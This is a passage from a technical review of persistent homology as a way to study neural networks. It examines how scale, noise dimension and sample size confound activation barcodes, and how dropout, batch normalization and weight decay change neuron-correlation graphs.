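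The same limitation applies to the other experiments on disks, rings and spheres. Their networks classify new points almost perfectly without a regularizer, so there is almost no generalization gap for a regularizer to reduce. A useful comparison would need a task on which the unregularized network overfits, such as classifying MNIST digits from a few hundred training images. It would also need several networks per setting, and the same inputs, distance and thresholds for all of them.

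## What changes a barcode besides shape

A barcode depends only on distances, so anything that changes the distances within an input cloud can change its barcode. Two clouds of the same shape have different barcodes if one is larger. Variation in many irrelevant directions can hide a real loop, and sampling more points usually raises total persistence. Weight decay and batch normalization can plausibly change both the size of a cloud and the number of directions in which it varies. If a regularized network has a different barcode from an unregularized one, these simpler explanations have to be ruled out before the difference counts as topological.

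### Scale

Multiplying every activation by c multiplies every distance by c, and so every birth, death and persistence. For example, doubling the unit square moves its loop's birth from 1 to 2 and its death from 1.41 to 2.83, so the loop's persistence rises from 0.41 to 0.83.

In a network without normalization, smaller weights can shorten the bars without changing the shape of the activations. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying the weights of every layer by a positive c multiplies the activations of layer ℓ by c^ℓ, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x). With c = 0.9, every bar at layer 5 shrinks to 59% of its length, so total persistence there falls by 41%. The outputs shrink too but keep their order, so the network still assigns each image to the same class and its accuracy stays the same.

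Batch normalization breaks this link between weights and activations. It divides by the standard deviation, so doubling the weights that feed a neuron leaves the normalized value unchanged, as *Norm matters* (2018) points out. The size of the cloud then depends on the learned scale g and shift s. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), multiplying all the g and s values of any layer except the last by the same positive number doesn't change the loss of a fully normalized ReLU network, because the next normalization cancels the change. The loss therefore doesn't fix the size of these clouds, and weight decay can shrink them if it acts on g and s. *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) adds that decay on g and s can also regularize the network if some path leads from the layer to the output without another normalization.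 Residual networks have such paths because their shortcut connections carry activations past some layers.

In networks with normalization, the size of the weights is a poor guide to the size of the activation cloud. In experiments with four strengths of weight decay, *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) found that the weights shrank far more in two layers followed by normalization than in the output layer. Because of the normalization, the size of the weights in those two layers has no effect on the activations.

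Weight decay can also change when a cloud shrinks. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) studies neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the last hidden layer's activations for each class converge to a single point. In a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, the mean activation norm (the average length of an activation vector) fell from about 27 at epoch 10 to 1.06 at epoch 310, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Most of the proportional fall came after epoch 200, when Rupa changed the loss function, so ordinary training may not shrink a cloud this much. Across three strengths of weight decay from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, the norm at collapse stayed between 0.98 and 1.08, but the average epoch of collapse ranged from 290 to 380. At epoch 300, two of these networks could therefore differ in scale only because one was closer to collapse. Comparing them at the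 same degree of collapse, as well as at the same epoch, would show whether this explains the difference.

### Removing scale

Wheeler and colleagues removed scale by dividing by the cloud's diameter. The diameter depends on only two points, so a single outlying image can shrink all the other bars. The root-mean-square distance from the centre is less sensitive to a single outlier because it depends on all the points. Dividing by either number preserves the cloud's shape.

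Other common normalizations change the shape. Dividing each activation vector by its own length keeps only its direction. In the toy layer, image A has activations (0, 0), so it has no direction. The other three corners of the square move onto a quarter circle, and no loop remains, even if A stays at the origin. Standardizing each neuron, as batch normalization does before it applies g and s, stretches the cloud by different amounts along different axes.

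Many researchers use cosine dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the vectors after scaling each to length 1. Squaring keeps the edges in the same order, so cosine dissimilarity and Euclidean distance on the scaled vectors produce the same loops, but with bars of different lengths. A loop whose death is 1.26 times its birth under Euclidean distance has a ratio of about 1.6 under cosine dissimilarity.

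Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, recommend this death-to-birth ratio instead of persistence. For the square's loop, the ratio is √2 at any scale. Outliers also distort it less, because a few stray points can form a wide loop with high persistence, but that loop appears late, which keeps its ratio low. The ratio is useful only for loops and higher-dimensional holes, because β0 bars start at 0.

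Bobrowski and Skraba also conjecture that, after a suitable transformation, the ratios of noise loops follow the same distribution whatever process generated the points. For Vietoris–Rips barcodes their proposed distribution implies a simple rule:

P(ratio ≥ r) = r^(−κ), with κ = exp(−0.577 − m)

Here m is the average of ln ln(ratio) over the loops in the barcode. If κ were 20, about one noise loop in a thousand would reach the square's ratio of √2, and about one in a hundred would reach 1.26. A barcode with 200 noise loops would contain about two above 1.26. Simulations, image patches and audio recordings fit the conjecture, but it concerns large samples in a fixed number of dimensions. A few hundred images in a layer of 512 neurons may not meet that condition.

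### Label noise and activation size

Sun, Mo and colleagues ran the most detailed test of the scale problem in *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (October 2026). They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Before training, they gave random labels to a fraction of the images. A random label is right about one time in ten, so randomizing half the labels makes about 45% of them wrong. After training, the researchers recorded the last hidden layer's activations for 300 test images and added up the persistence of the loops, leaving out bars shorter than 1% of the longest.

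At epoch 10, total persistence was lower when labels were noisier (rank correlation −0.97). To see whether simpler statistics did as well, Sun and colleagues fitted straight lines that predict the noise setting from a single number, using five combinations of dataset and network. R² is the share of the variation in the noise setting that the line accounts for.

| Statistic at epoch 10 | Range of R² | Mean R² |
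|---|---|---|
| Mean activation norm | 0.890–0.990 | 0.936 |
| Raw loop persistence | 0.871–0.927 | 0.908 |
| Diameter of the cloud | 0.566–0.972 | 0.790 |
| Loop persistence, vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.382–0.821 | 0.606 |
| Loop persistence divided by β0 persistence | 0.115–0.757 | 0.500 |

The mean activation norm, which requires no topology, fitted label noise better on average than raw persistence did. The gap was wider without the runs whose labels were completely random, at 0.892 for the norm and 0.729 for persistence. Persistence fitted much worse once the effect of the cloud's size was removed, so much of its association with label noise probably comes from size. Each line was fitted and scored on the same runs, so these values would probably be lower on new runs.

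Size does not explain everything. If label noise only rescaled the cloud, loop persistence and β0 persistence would change by the same factor, and plotting the logarithm of one against the logarithm of the other would give a slope of 1. At epoch 50, the slope for ResNet-18 was 1.58 (95% interval 1.06 to 2.05). For ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer, it was 1.03, close to what pure rescaling would give.

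Sun and colleagues then compared correctly labelled and mislabelled training images inside the same trained network, which largely avoids differences in scale between networks. The two groups were indistinguishable at epoch 10. By epoch 50, the mislabelled images had 1.29 times as much loop persistence as the correctly labelled ones at a noise setting of 0.25, and 1.37 times as much at 0.5. The difference remained after dividing by the diameter (1.44 and 1.46) or by β0 persistence (1.23 and 1.28). It had the same direction in all eight repetitions on every measure, except in one repetition on one measure. The network still assigned 71–79% of the mislabelled images to their original class and only 7–11% to the class given by their wrong label, so the difference appeared before the network had learned most of the wrong labels.

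This difference survived normalization but may still not be topological. For each group, Sun and colleagues generated random points from normal distributions with the same class means and covariances. The groups did not differ detectably in how far their persistence exceeded that of the random points, so the positions and spreads of the classes could explain the difference. The groups also contained different mixtures of classes.

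The choice of normalization can determine whether an effect appears. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, networks trained on noisy labels began with less persistence than networks trained on clean labels but later overtook them, by epoch 30 for raw distances and by epoch 20 under all four normalizations tested. In a simpler network on MNIST, the noisy runs overtook the clean ones at epoch 30 for raw distances and for directions alone, but never after root-mean-square rescaling or standardizing each neuron.

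An appendix to the study compares regularizers, which partly fills the gap in the literature described earlier. It reports raw loop persistence at epoch 50 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over noise levels. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label.

| Training method | Accuracy on test images | Raw loop persistence |
|---|---|---|
| High weight decay | 46.8% | 164 |
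| Label smoothing | 52.8% | 174 |
| Dropout | 52.3% | 352 |
| Baseline | 52.5% | 357 |

Dropout barely changed persistence, while label smoothing and high weight decay each cut it by about half. Shrinking the point cloud to half its size without changing its shape would also halve persistence, and the appendix has no normalized figures that could rule this out. Accuracy did not track persistence, since one of the two methods that halved persistence left accuracy almost unchanged and the other lowered it by nearly six percentage points.

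### Dimension

Activations recorded in test mode contain no random noise, but images differ in ways unrelated to a given loop, such as lighting or background, and this variation acts as noise. If it has standard deviation σ in each of d directions, the difference between two images' activations has variance 2σ² in each direction, so the noise adds about 2dσ² to every squared distance.

When many points lie on a unit circle, their loop appears at a threshold near 0 and disappears near √3, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle. Noise raises the first threshold to about √(2dσ²) and the second to about √(3 + 2dσ²). The table uses σ = 0.05.

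| Noisy directions d | Birth | Death | Persistence | Death-to-birth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 1.75 | 1.52 | 7.81 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.83 | 0.59 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | 7.28 | 0.21 | 1.03 |

The noise in each direction, σ, is only a twentieth of the circle's radius, but noise in a thousand directions almost hides the loop. As the number of directions, d, grows, the true loop's bar shrinks, while the bars of false loops stay about the same length because the distance between two noisy points still varies by roughly σ around its average.

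Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, observed this in simulations. In two dimensions, noise pushed some points into the middle of the circle, so the loop filled in earlier. In 20 dimensions it delayed the loop's birth, and in 50 it delayed both birth and death. At σ = 0.25 in 50 dimensions, the true loop no longer stood out from the false ones. The formulas above give a ratio of about 1.22 for that case.

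In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (2024), Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues proved how noise changes a barcode as the number of noisy dimensions d grows, with the number of points fixed and the true data confined to a few dimensions. With noise of variance ν in each coordinate, every distance between two points becomes √(2νd) plus a bounded error. The points therefore approach the corners of a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal. In a Vietoris–Rips filtration, all the edges and triangles of such a simplex enter at once, so no loop forms. For the noisy cloud, the largest death-to-birth ratio of any loop tends to 1. When the filtration uses distances, the bottleneck distance between the true and observed β0 diagrams grows without limit, like √(2νd)/2. This does not contradict the stability theorem, because the theorem's bound grows with the amount by which the noise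 changes the distances.

The Čech complex performs worse. It fills in a triangle only when balls around the three corners share a common point. Hiraoka and colleagues' formulas imply that the Čech complex of a regular simplex has false loops with a death-to-birth ratio of √(4/3), about 1.15, whatever the original data looked like.

As a remedy, they studied a version of principal component analysis that keeps only the directions of greatest variance and rescales them. This stops the error from growing with d, but the error may still be large, and their proof shows that noise largely determines which directions the method keeps. Damrich and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the true number of dimensions. They prefer to connect each point to its nearest neighbours and measure distances using random walks on the resulting graph. One such distance, effective resistance, is based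 on the average number of steps a walk takes from one point to another and back. Because a walk can take many routes, a single stray edge across the circle has little effect on this distance, whereas it can destroy the loop under the shortest-path distance that Naitzat and colleagues used.

The damage that irrelevant variation does to a barcode depends on how many directions the variation occupies, which can be far fewer than the number of neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons with noise in ten directions belongs in the first row of the table. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) conclude in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* that persistent homology generally fails to give meaningful measurements in high dimensions, but this is too strong for activations.

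Regularizers may change the number of noisy directions. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices, which limits how many independent directions a layer's output can have before φ is applied. If weight decay reduced the noisy directions from 1,000 to 100, the circle's ratio would rise from 1.26 to 2.65 even though the circle had not changed. Someone comparing the barcodes could wrongly conclude that weight decay had created a loop. Batch normalization could have the opposite effect because it gives all neurons the same variance, including those that barely vary, before g rescales them.

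One way to check is to report the effective dimension alongside the barcode. A common measure is (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. Sun and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.83 with raw loop persistence for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but at 0.00 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Effective dimension can therefore seriously confound some experiments but not others.

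### Sample size and computing time

Total persistence also depends on the number of points. For ViT-Tiny trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, Sun and colleagues obtained 32.1 from 300 images and 118.8 from 1,000 images at the same epoch. The baseline in their table of regularizers is 357, but a slightly deeper network in the same study ended at 31.7 on clean labels, so the table's values probably come from more points or from a sum over classes.

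Small samples can still rank networks reliably. Across 433 configurations, rankings based on 300 points correlated at 0.973 with rankings based on 2,000. In ResNet-18, the correlation with label noise was −0.850 at 100 points and −0.945 at every sample size from 200 to 2,000. These figures justify comparing networks at the same sample size, but not comparing totals from different sample sizes.

The choice of points also affects the barcode. *Towards Scalable Persistence-Based Topological Optimization* (2026) warns that uniform random sampling takes too many points from dense regions and misses sparse boundaries. It proposes projecting the cloud onto a random line and sampling evenly along the sorted points. This covers a single cloud better, but it could select different images for each network. Choosing the images once, before looking at any activations, avoids this, and repeating the analysis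 with several sets of images shows how much the barcode depends on the choice.

Computing a barcode takes little time at these sizes. Sun and colleagues needed 0.06 seconds for 300 points and 2.9 seconds for 2,000. Their persistent homology computations used about 50 hours of processor time in all, against about 2,400 hours of graphics-processor time for the main training runs. For most comparisons, training enough networks takes most of the computing time. A barcode for a full test set of 10,000 images would take far longer, because the set has about 167 billion triangles.

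### Null models and repeated training

*A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* describes comparison with a null model as a common need in applications. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed the activations of four language models during further training on examples of helpful and harmless answers. As a control, they drew the same number of points, in the same number of dimensions, from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Even this featureless cloud had about 238 loops, which shows why the comparison is needed.

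The control also reproduced one of their β0 statistics, persistence entropy, which measures how evenly total persistence is divided among the bars. They computed each barcode from a sample of 160 points, which gives 159 finite β0 bars. The entropy of such a barcode is highest when all the bars are equally long, at ln 159, or 5.07. The random cloud had an entropy of about 5.07, as the results of Hiraoka and colleagues would predict, and the trained models came close to that. A high entropy on its own is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned.

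Malhotra and colleagues also tracked the cloud's centre, its total variance and the mean distance between its points. These are simple measures to compare the barcodes against, as the variance of the weights is for topological measures built from weights. All three showed the same early burst of change as the loops, then returned to their baseline while the loop barcodes kept changing. This suggests the barcodes contain information that the simple measures don't, but false loops that keep shifting would also make successive barcodes differ. Comparing two almost identical versions of a model would show how much change to expect from false loops alone.

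Finally, a sample of images cannot replace a second training run. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 overlapping samples from each cloud and found that treating them as independent observations greatly exaggerated statistical significance. They therefore averaged the samples, and repeated the early part of training three times for three of the models. They found no significant difference between the kinds of training examples they compared during the initial burst, with p-values of 0.92 or higher. In a comparison of regularizers, the number of observations is also the number of separately trained networks, however many images each one processes.

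## Graphs of correlated neurons under dropout and batch normalization

Doubling all of a neuron's activations leaves its correlations with other neurons unchanged, so a graph of correlated neurons avoids the scale problem that complicates barcodes of input clouds. Neuron graphs have also given the most direct topological comparison of regularizers so far. With 20 networks per setting, *Functional Network* found that dropout and batch normalization changed the Betti curves of the graph in opposite directions. Correlations were stronger under dropout and weaker under batch normalization, which explains much of that difference. The evidence that loops or clusters of neurons explain the gains in accuracy is much weaker.

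### From activations to Betti curves

The method comes from brain research, where scientists correlate the activity of brain regions over time and treat strongly correlated regions as connected. Zhang, Dong, Zhang and Lin pass m inputs through a trained, fully connected network and record every hidden neuron, from all hidden layers, in one activation matrix. If neuron i outputs a_ki for input k and its mean output is ā_i, the Pearson correlation between neurons i and j is

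r_ij = Σₖ (a_ki − ā_i)(a_kj − ā_j) / √( Σₖ (a_ki − ā_i)² · Σₖ (a_kj − ā_j)² )

The edge between neurons i and j has weight |r_ij|, the absolute value of their correlation, so two neurons count as strongly connected even if one's activation falls whenever the other's rises. Every pair gets an edge, including pairs in the same layer and pairs in layers with no direct connection.

The filtration starts at threshold t = 1 with only the neurons. As t falls towards 0, each edge enters once its weight exceeds t. A triangle or larger clique (a set of neurons that are all connected to one another) enters with its weakest edge. This is the Vietoris–Rips filtration with 1 − |r_ij| in place of distance.

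Take four neurons with |r₁₂| = 0.9, |r₃₄| = 0.8, |r₂₃| = 0.5, |r₁₄| = 0.4, |r₁₃| = 0.2 and |r₂₄| = 0.1. (These values can occur together, for example if r₁₄ and r₂₄ are negative and the others positive.)

| Threshold | What has just entered | β0 | β1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 ≤ t < 1 | four neurons | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 ≤ t < 0.9 | edge 1–2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 ≤ t < 0.8 | edge 3–4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 ≤ t < 0.5 | edge 2–3 | 1 | 0 |
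| 0.2 ≤ t < 0.4 | edge 1–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 ≤ t < 0.2 | edge 1–3 and two triangles | 1 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ t < 0.1 | edge 2–4 and everything else | 1 | 0 |

The pieces merge at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At 0.4 the edge between neurons 1 and 4 closes a loop through all four. At 0.2 the edge between 1 and 3 cuts across the loop, and the two resulting triangles fill it in.

Uniformly shrinking the weights of a ReLU network without biases shortened every bar of the input cloud, but it does not change this graph. Batch normalization can change it. The normalized value x̂ enters the activation function as g·x̂ + s, which equals g(x̂ + s/g). A positive g only scales the output of ReLU or leaky ReLU, so it cancels in the correlation, but the ratio s/g can change the correlation because it determines which inputs put the neuron on the steep side of the function. A ReLU neuron that outputs 0 for every input has no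 defined correlation. Leaky ReLU, which Zhang and colleagues used with a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, largely avoids this problem.

### The 2022 experiment

Zhang and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using eight architectures with two or three hidden layers of 100 to 500 neurons each. For every architecture, they trained 20 networks without regularization, 20 with 50% dropout and 20 with batch normalization. The networks within a group differed only in their random starting weights, and all trained for 100 epochs. They computed Betti curves for four of the architectures, which had 600 to 1,300 hidden neurons.

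They also measured ordinary graph properties, which require each edge to be either present or absent. To build this graph, they kept the maximum spanning tree, so that the graph stayed connected, and then added the strongest remaining edges until it reached a chosen density, the fraction of possible edges that are present. They repeated this for densities from 2.5% to 20%. The average path length is the mean of l_ij over all pairs of neurons, where l_ij is the smallest number of edges on a path from neuron i to neuron j, and the global efficiency is the mean of 1/l_ij. A neuron's clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of its neighbours that are connected to each other, and the graph's coefficient is the average over neurons.

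In the example above, the graph with four edges is a square. Four pairs of neurons are one step apart and two pairs are two steps apart, so the average path length is 8/6, or 1.33, and the efficiency is 5/6, or 0.83. No two neighbours of a neuron are connected, so the clustering coefficient is 0. If the four edges instead formed a triangle with the fourth neuron attached to one corner, path length and efficiency would stay the same but the clustering coefficient would rise to 0.58.

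The table gives the direction of each difference from the unregularized networks.

| Measure | Dropout | Batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| β0 at the same threshold | lower | higher |
| Peak of the β1 curve | lower | higher |
| Clustering coefficient | higher | lower |
| Average path length | longer | shorter |
| Global efficiency | lower | higher |

The graph properties and Betti curves varied little between networks in the same group. Both regularizers raised the median test accuracy.

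To compare whole curves, Zhang and colleagues define a Betti distance between networks i and j:

d_k(i, j) = ∫ |β_k^i(t) − β_k^j(t)|² dt

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Two curves that differ by one piece over a range of 0.1 are 0.1 apart, while curves that differ by ten pieces over the same range are 10 apart. The researchers then used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar networks or groups of networks, without using information about how they were trained. Clustering by either the β0 distance d₀ or the β1 distance d₁ recovered the three groups, but clustering by differences in test accuracy did not. The distance d₀ separated the groups best. Under d₁, the dropout networks lay fairly close to the unregularized ones, so dropout affected loops less than batch normalization did.

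### What a lower β0 means

Zhang and colleagues read the low β0 of dropout networks as evidence of "functional groups", sets of neurons that encode similar features and therefore join early in the filtration. But β0 has a simpler description. The edges that merge pieces are those of the maximum spanning tree, and a tree edge of weight w leaves two pieces separate until the threshold falls below w. So

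β0(t) = 1 + (number of tree edges with weight at most t)

In the example, the tree's weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. At t = 0.6, only the 0.5 edge is at or below the threshold, so β0 = 2. Integrating β0(t) − 1 from 0 to 1 gives the sum of 1 − w over the tree edges, here 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8. For a fixed number of neurons, the area under the β0 curve and the average weight of the tree therefore determine each other. A lower curve under dropout means the correlations linking the neurons are stronger, and a higher curve under batch normalization means they are weaker.

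The number of pieces doesn't determine how neurons are grouped. Eight neurons in four pieces could be four pairs, or one group of five and three isolated neurons. The higher clustering coefficient under dropout is better evidence for groups, though strong correlations can also raise the coefficient.

Any change that preserves the order of the correlations also preserves the peak of the β1 curve. If a change in training squared every correlation, the weights in the example would become 0.81, 0.64, 0.25, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, and β0 at t = 0.4 would rise from 1 to 2. But the edges would still enter in the same order, so the same loop would form and fill in at lower thresholds, and the peak of β1 would remain 1. Batch normalization must therefore have changed which pairs of neurons correlate more strongly than others, as well as the overall strength of the correlations.

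The extra loops could come from edges entering the graph in a more random order. If the six edges between four neurons entered in random order, a loop would form one time in five, whenever the last two edges shared no neuron. If the neurons lay along a line and correlated less the farther apart they were, no loop would form, because any edge that closed a cycle would also complete triangles that filled it. A more random pattern of correlations could therefore explain both the high β1 peak and the low clustering under batch normalization. A null model that randomly reassigns the correlations among pairs of neurons would give the number of loops expected without any structure.

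Plotting β1 against the fraction of edges present, instead of the correlation threshold, can separate the order of the edges from their strength. *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity* (2026) uses such curves, which Giusti and colleagues introduced for brain recordings. Any two graphs whose edges have the same order produce identical curves, so a comparison of regularizers would not confuse a graph that has more loops with one that has the same loops at a different strength.

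### Strong correlations and clustered graphs

Fixing the density gives every graph the same number of edges, but overall correlation strength still influences the graphs. Van den Heuvel, de Lange and colleagues (2017) described this problem in brain imaging in *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity networks*. A weakly correlated network can reach the fixed number of edges only by including lower correlations, which are more likely to be accidents of the sample. These accidental edges act as shortcuts that raise efficiency and lower clustering, while stronger overall correlation has the opposite effect. When van den Heuvel and colleagues grouped healthy people only by overall correlation strength, they found the kinds of differences that other studies had reported between patients and controls.

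Batch normalization had weaker tree correlations, higher efficiency and lower clustering, while dropout showed the opposite on all three measures. Both results match the pattern in the brain data. The mechanism may be weaker here, because a network can process far more inputs than a scanner can record time points. The sampling error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 images and 0.03 for a brain scan with 1,200 time points, even if those points were independent.

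Strong correlations also force clustering in a way that more data cannot cure. If neuron 1 has positive correlations r₁₂ and r₁₃ with two others, those two must satisfy

r₂₃ ≥ r₁₂r₁₃ − √( (1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₁₃²) )

If r₁₂ and r₁₃ are both 0.9, r₂₃ must be at least 0.62. If both are 0.5, r₂₃ can be zero or even as low as −0.5. *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* states that, for positive r₁₂ and r₁₃, r₂₃ must also be positive when r₁₂² + r₁₃² > 1, and that in practice r₂₃ is usually well above its lower bound. Triangles in a correlation graph are therefore partly a result of the mathematical properties of correlation.

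This also weakens a comparison between neural networks and brains. Zhang and colleagues computed a small-world coefficient, which is the neuron graph's clustering relative to a random graph, divided by its path length relative to the same random graph. A value above 1 means that neighbours cluster together although any two nodes are only a few steps apart. At a density of 2.5%, all their networks exceeded 1, with values of 3.0 to 5.0 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.6 to 2.6 on Fashion-MNIST. But *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* cites work by Zalesky, Fornito and Bullmore in which even correlation graphs of independent signals were small-world. A random graph is too easy a baseline because nothing in it forces triangles. A graph built from random activations with a similar distribution of correlations would be a fairer baseline.

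To check the regularization result directly, researchers could report each group's mean |r|, over both the selected edges and all pairs, alongside the graph measures. Two networks with top correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 can have the same strong edges but very different averages. Researchers can also analyse the graphs using both absolute thresholds and fixed density. *Connectome disruptions after hypoxic-ischaemic injury associate with consciousness disorder severity* began with absolute thresholds, because a fixed density can retain spurious links in weakly connected brains, and then repeated the analysis at fixed density.

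### Coding and fault tolerance

Zhang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the extra loops under batch normalization reflect a greater capacity to encode features. They draw on earlier findings that loops in a network's weights can reflect combined effects of many neurons, and that batch normalization lets networks use more of the useful features in the data. Neither finding shows that a loop in a correlation graph encodes anything. Their own comparison also counts against a general link between loops and performance, because dropout lowered the peak of β1 but still raised median accuracy.

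Dropout and batch normalization might work in different ways, with loops mattering only under batch normalization. If so, among the 20 batch-normalized networks of one architecture, those with more loops should generalize better. Zhang and colleagues did not compare loops with accuracy within a group. The small variation between their networks might also make any relation hard to detect, so varying the strength of a regularizer would probably be a better test.

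They infer that dropout makes a network more robust and that batch normalization makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples, because a highly clustered network can survive the random loss of nodes. Clustering helps a power grid or a road network by providing other routes when one fails, but the edges in a neuron graph represent correlations. Two neurons in the same layer can have a correlation of 0.9 without either sending a signal to the other. The same objection applies to interpreting global efficiency as the speed of information transfer.

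Random loss of neurons is also a different threat from an image altered on purpose to fool the network. Zhang and colleagues took the two regularizers' effects on robustness from earlier studies and did not attack their own networks or delete neurons from them. Dropout removes half of the neurons at every training step, which explains without graph theory why a network should tolerate missing neurons. Zhang and colleagues also argue that the opposite effects of dropout and batch normalization explain why combining them can hurt performance, but they did not train any networks with both.

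Recovering the three groups shows that each regularizer changes the correlations consistently, but not that these changes affect performance. Test accuracy was a weak baseline because both regularizers raise it, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one caused the improvement. Mean |r| would be a stronger baseline. If it separated the groups equally well, the Betti curves would have added nothing to the classification.

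### Does dropout make neurons more correlated?

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout to stop features from depending on specific other features. Stronger correlations don't necessarily mean that dropout has failed, because two neurons that duplicate each other correlate strongly without either one depending on the other. Duplicates are useful in a network that loses half of its neurons at every training step, since one may remain when the other is dropped.

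Results from other measurements are mixed. In *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015), dropout lowered the covariance between hidden neurons in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. This led to a method that trains networks to reduce covariance directly. But covariance equals the correlation multiplied by both neurons' standard deviations, so if dropout halved every neuron's standard deviation, covariance would fall to a quarter with no change in correlation.

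*Analytic theory of dropout regularization* (2025) studies a small "student" network that learns to imitate a "teacher" network from noisy examples. In the theory, dropout reduces harmful correlations between the student's two hidden neurons, and the best amount of dropout increases with label noise. These correlations are between the parts of the neurons' weights that fit the noise, so they could fall even as the neurons' activations became more similar.

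The evidence closest to the 2022 result comes from *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024), which doesn't use topology. Total correlation measures how much information a whole set of neurons shares. In networks trained with 50% dropout, neurons in the first hidden layer shared slightly less information than in otherwise identical networks trained without it, but neurons in later layers shared substantially more. Zhang and colleagues' graph pools all hidden layers, so it would combine these two effects.

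The stronger correlations could not have come from leaving dropout on while recording activations. Dropout's random masks weaken correlations between neurons, as a derivation in *Rethinking the Usage of Batch Normalization and Dropout* (2019) confirms.

### Functional connectomes

*Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks* (Songdechakraiwut and Wu, 2025) tests weight decay, under the name L² regularization, as well as dropout and batch normalization. Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained 20 networks with each of the three regularizers and 20 with none. The networks for MNIST had hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and those for Fashion-MNIST had 256 and 128. For CIFAR-10 they used a convolutional network and built the graph only from its last two hidden layers, which also had 256 and 128 neurons. They tuned the training settings first and recorded activations on images that the networks had not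 trained on.

Their own method, called Top, leaves out triangles, so loops never fill in. Edges of the maximum spanning tree join separate pieces of the graph, and every other edge closes one independent loop. Top stores the weights of the tree edges in one sorted list and the remaining weights in another. The squared distance between two networks is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in these lists. The computation takes about a second for a graph with thousands of neurons and millions of edges.

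The two lists together contain every correlation exactly once, so Top comes close to comparing the distributions of correlation strengths. In the MNIST networks, 192 neurons form 18,336 pairs, of which 191 are tree edges and 18,145 are not. In the four-neuron example, the lists are (0.5, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4). Swapping |r₁₃| and |r₁₄| leaves both lists unchanged, so the distance between the old and new graphs is zero. But the edge between neurons 1 and 3 now enters at 0.4 and forms a filled triangle with neuron 2, and the loop in the clique filtration never appears.

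Songdechakraiwut and Wu also clustered the networks using ordinary loop barcodes, in which triangles fill loops, and using the raw correlations. They scored each clustering by purity, the fraction of networks labeled correctly when every network in a cluster is assigned that cluster's most common training method. The table compares Top with the raw correlations and with the Wasserstein distance between loop barcodes. This distance pairs up bars much as the bottleneck distance does, but adds up the displacements instead of taking the largest.

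| Dataset | Groups to separate | Raw correlations | Loop barcodes | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Batch normalization and none | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Dropout and none | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| | L² and none | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| | All four | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Batch normalization and none | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Dropout and none | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | L² and none | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
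| | All four | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch normalization and none | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Dropout and none | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | L² and none | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| | All four | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Batch normalization was the easiest to recognize, in line with its large effect on loops in the 2022 experiment. L² regularization was the hardest to recognize on MNIST. Purity measures how well the groups separate but doesn't show whether a regularizer raises or lowers the correlations, so these figures do not by themselves confirm the earlier pattern for dropout.

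The poor scores of the raw correlations are weak evidence for topology. That method compares the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 in one network with the correlation between neurons 1 and 2 in another, but neurons with the same number can have different roles in networks trained from different random starts. Sorting the correlations removes this problem. A histogram of correlation strengths would also remove it, without using pieces or loops, and would be a fairer baseline.

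Average test accuracy was the same for all four kinds of training, at 0.98 on MNIST, 0.89 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.76 on CIFAR-10. Clustering the graphs therefore distinguished regularizers among networks that performed equally well.

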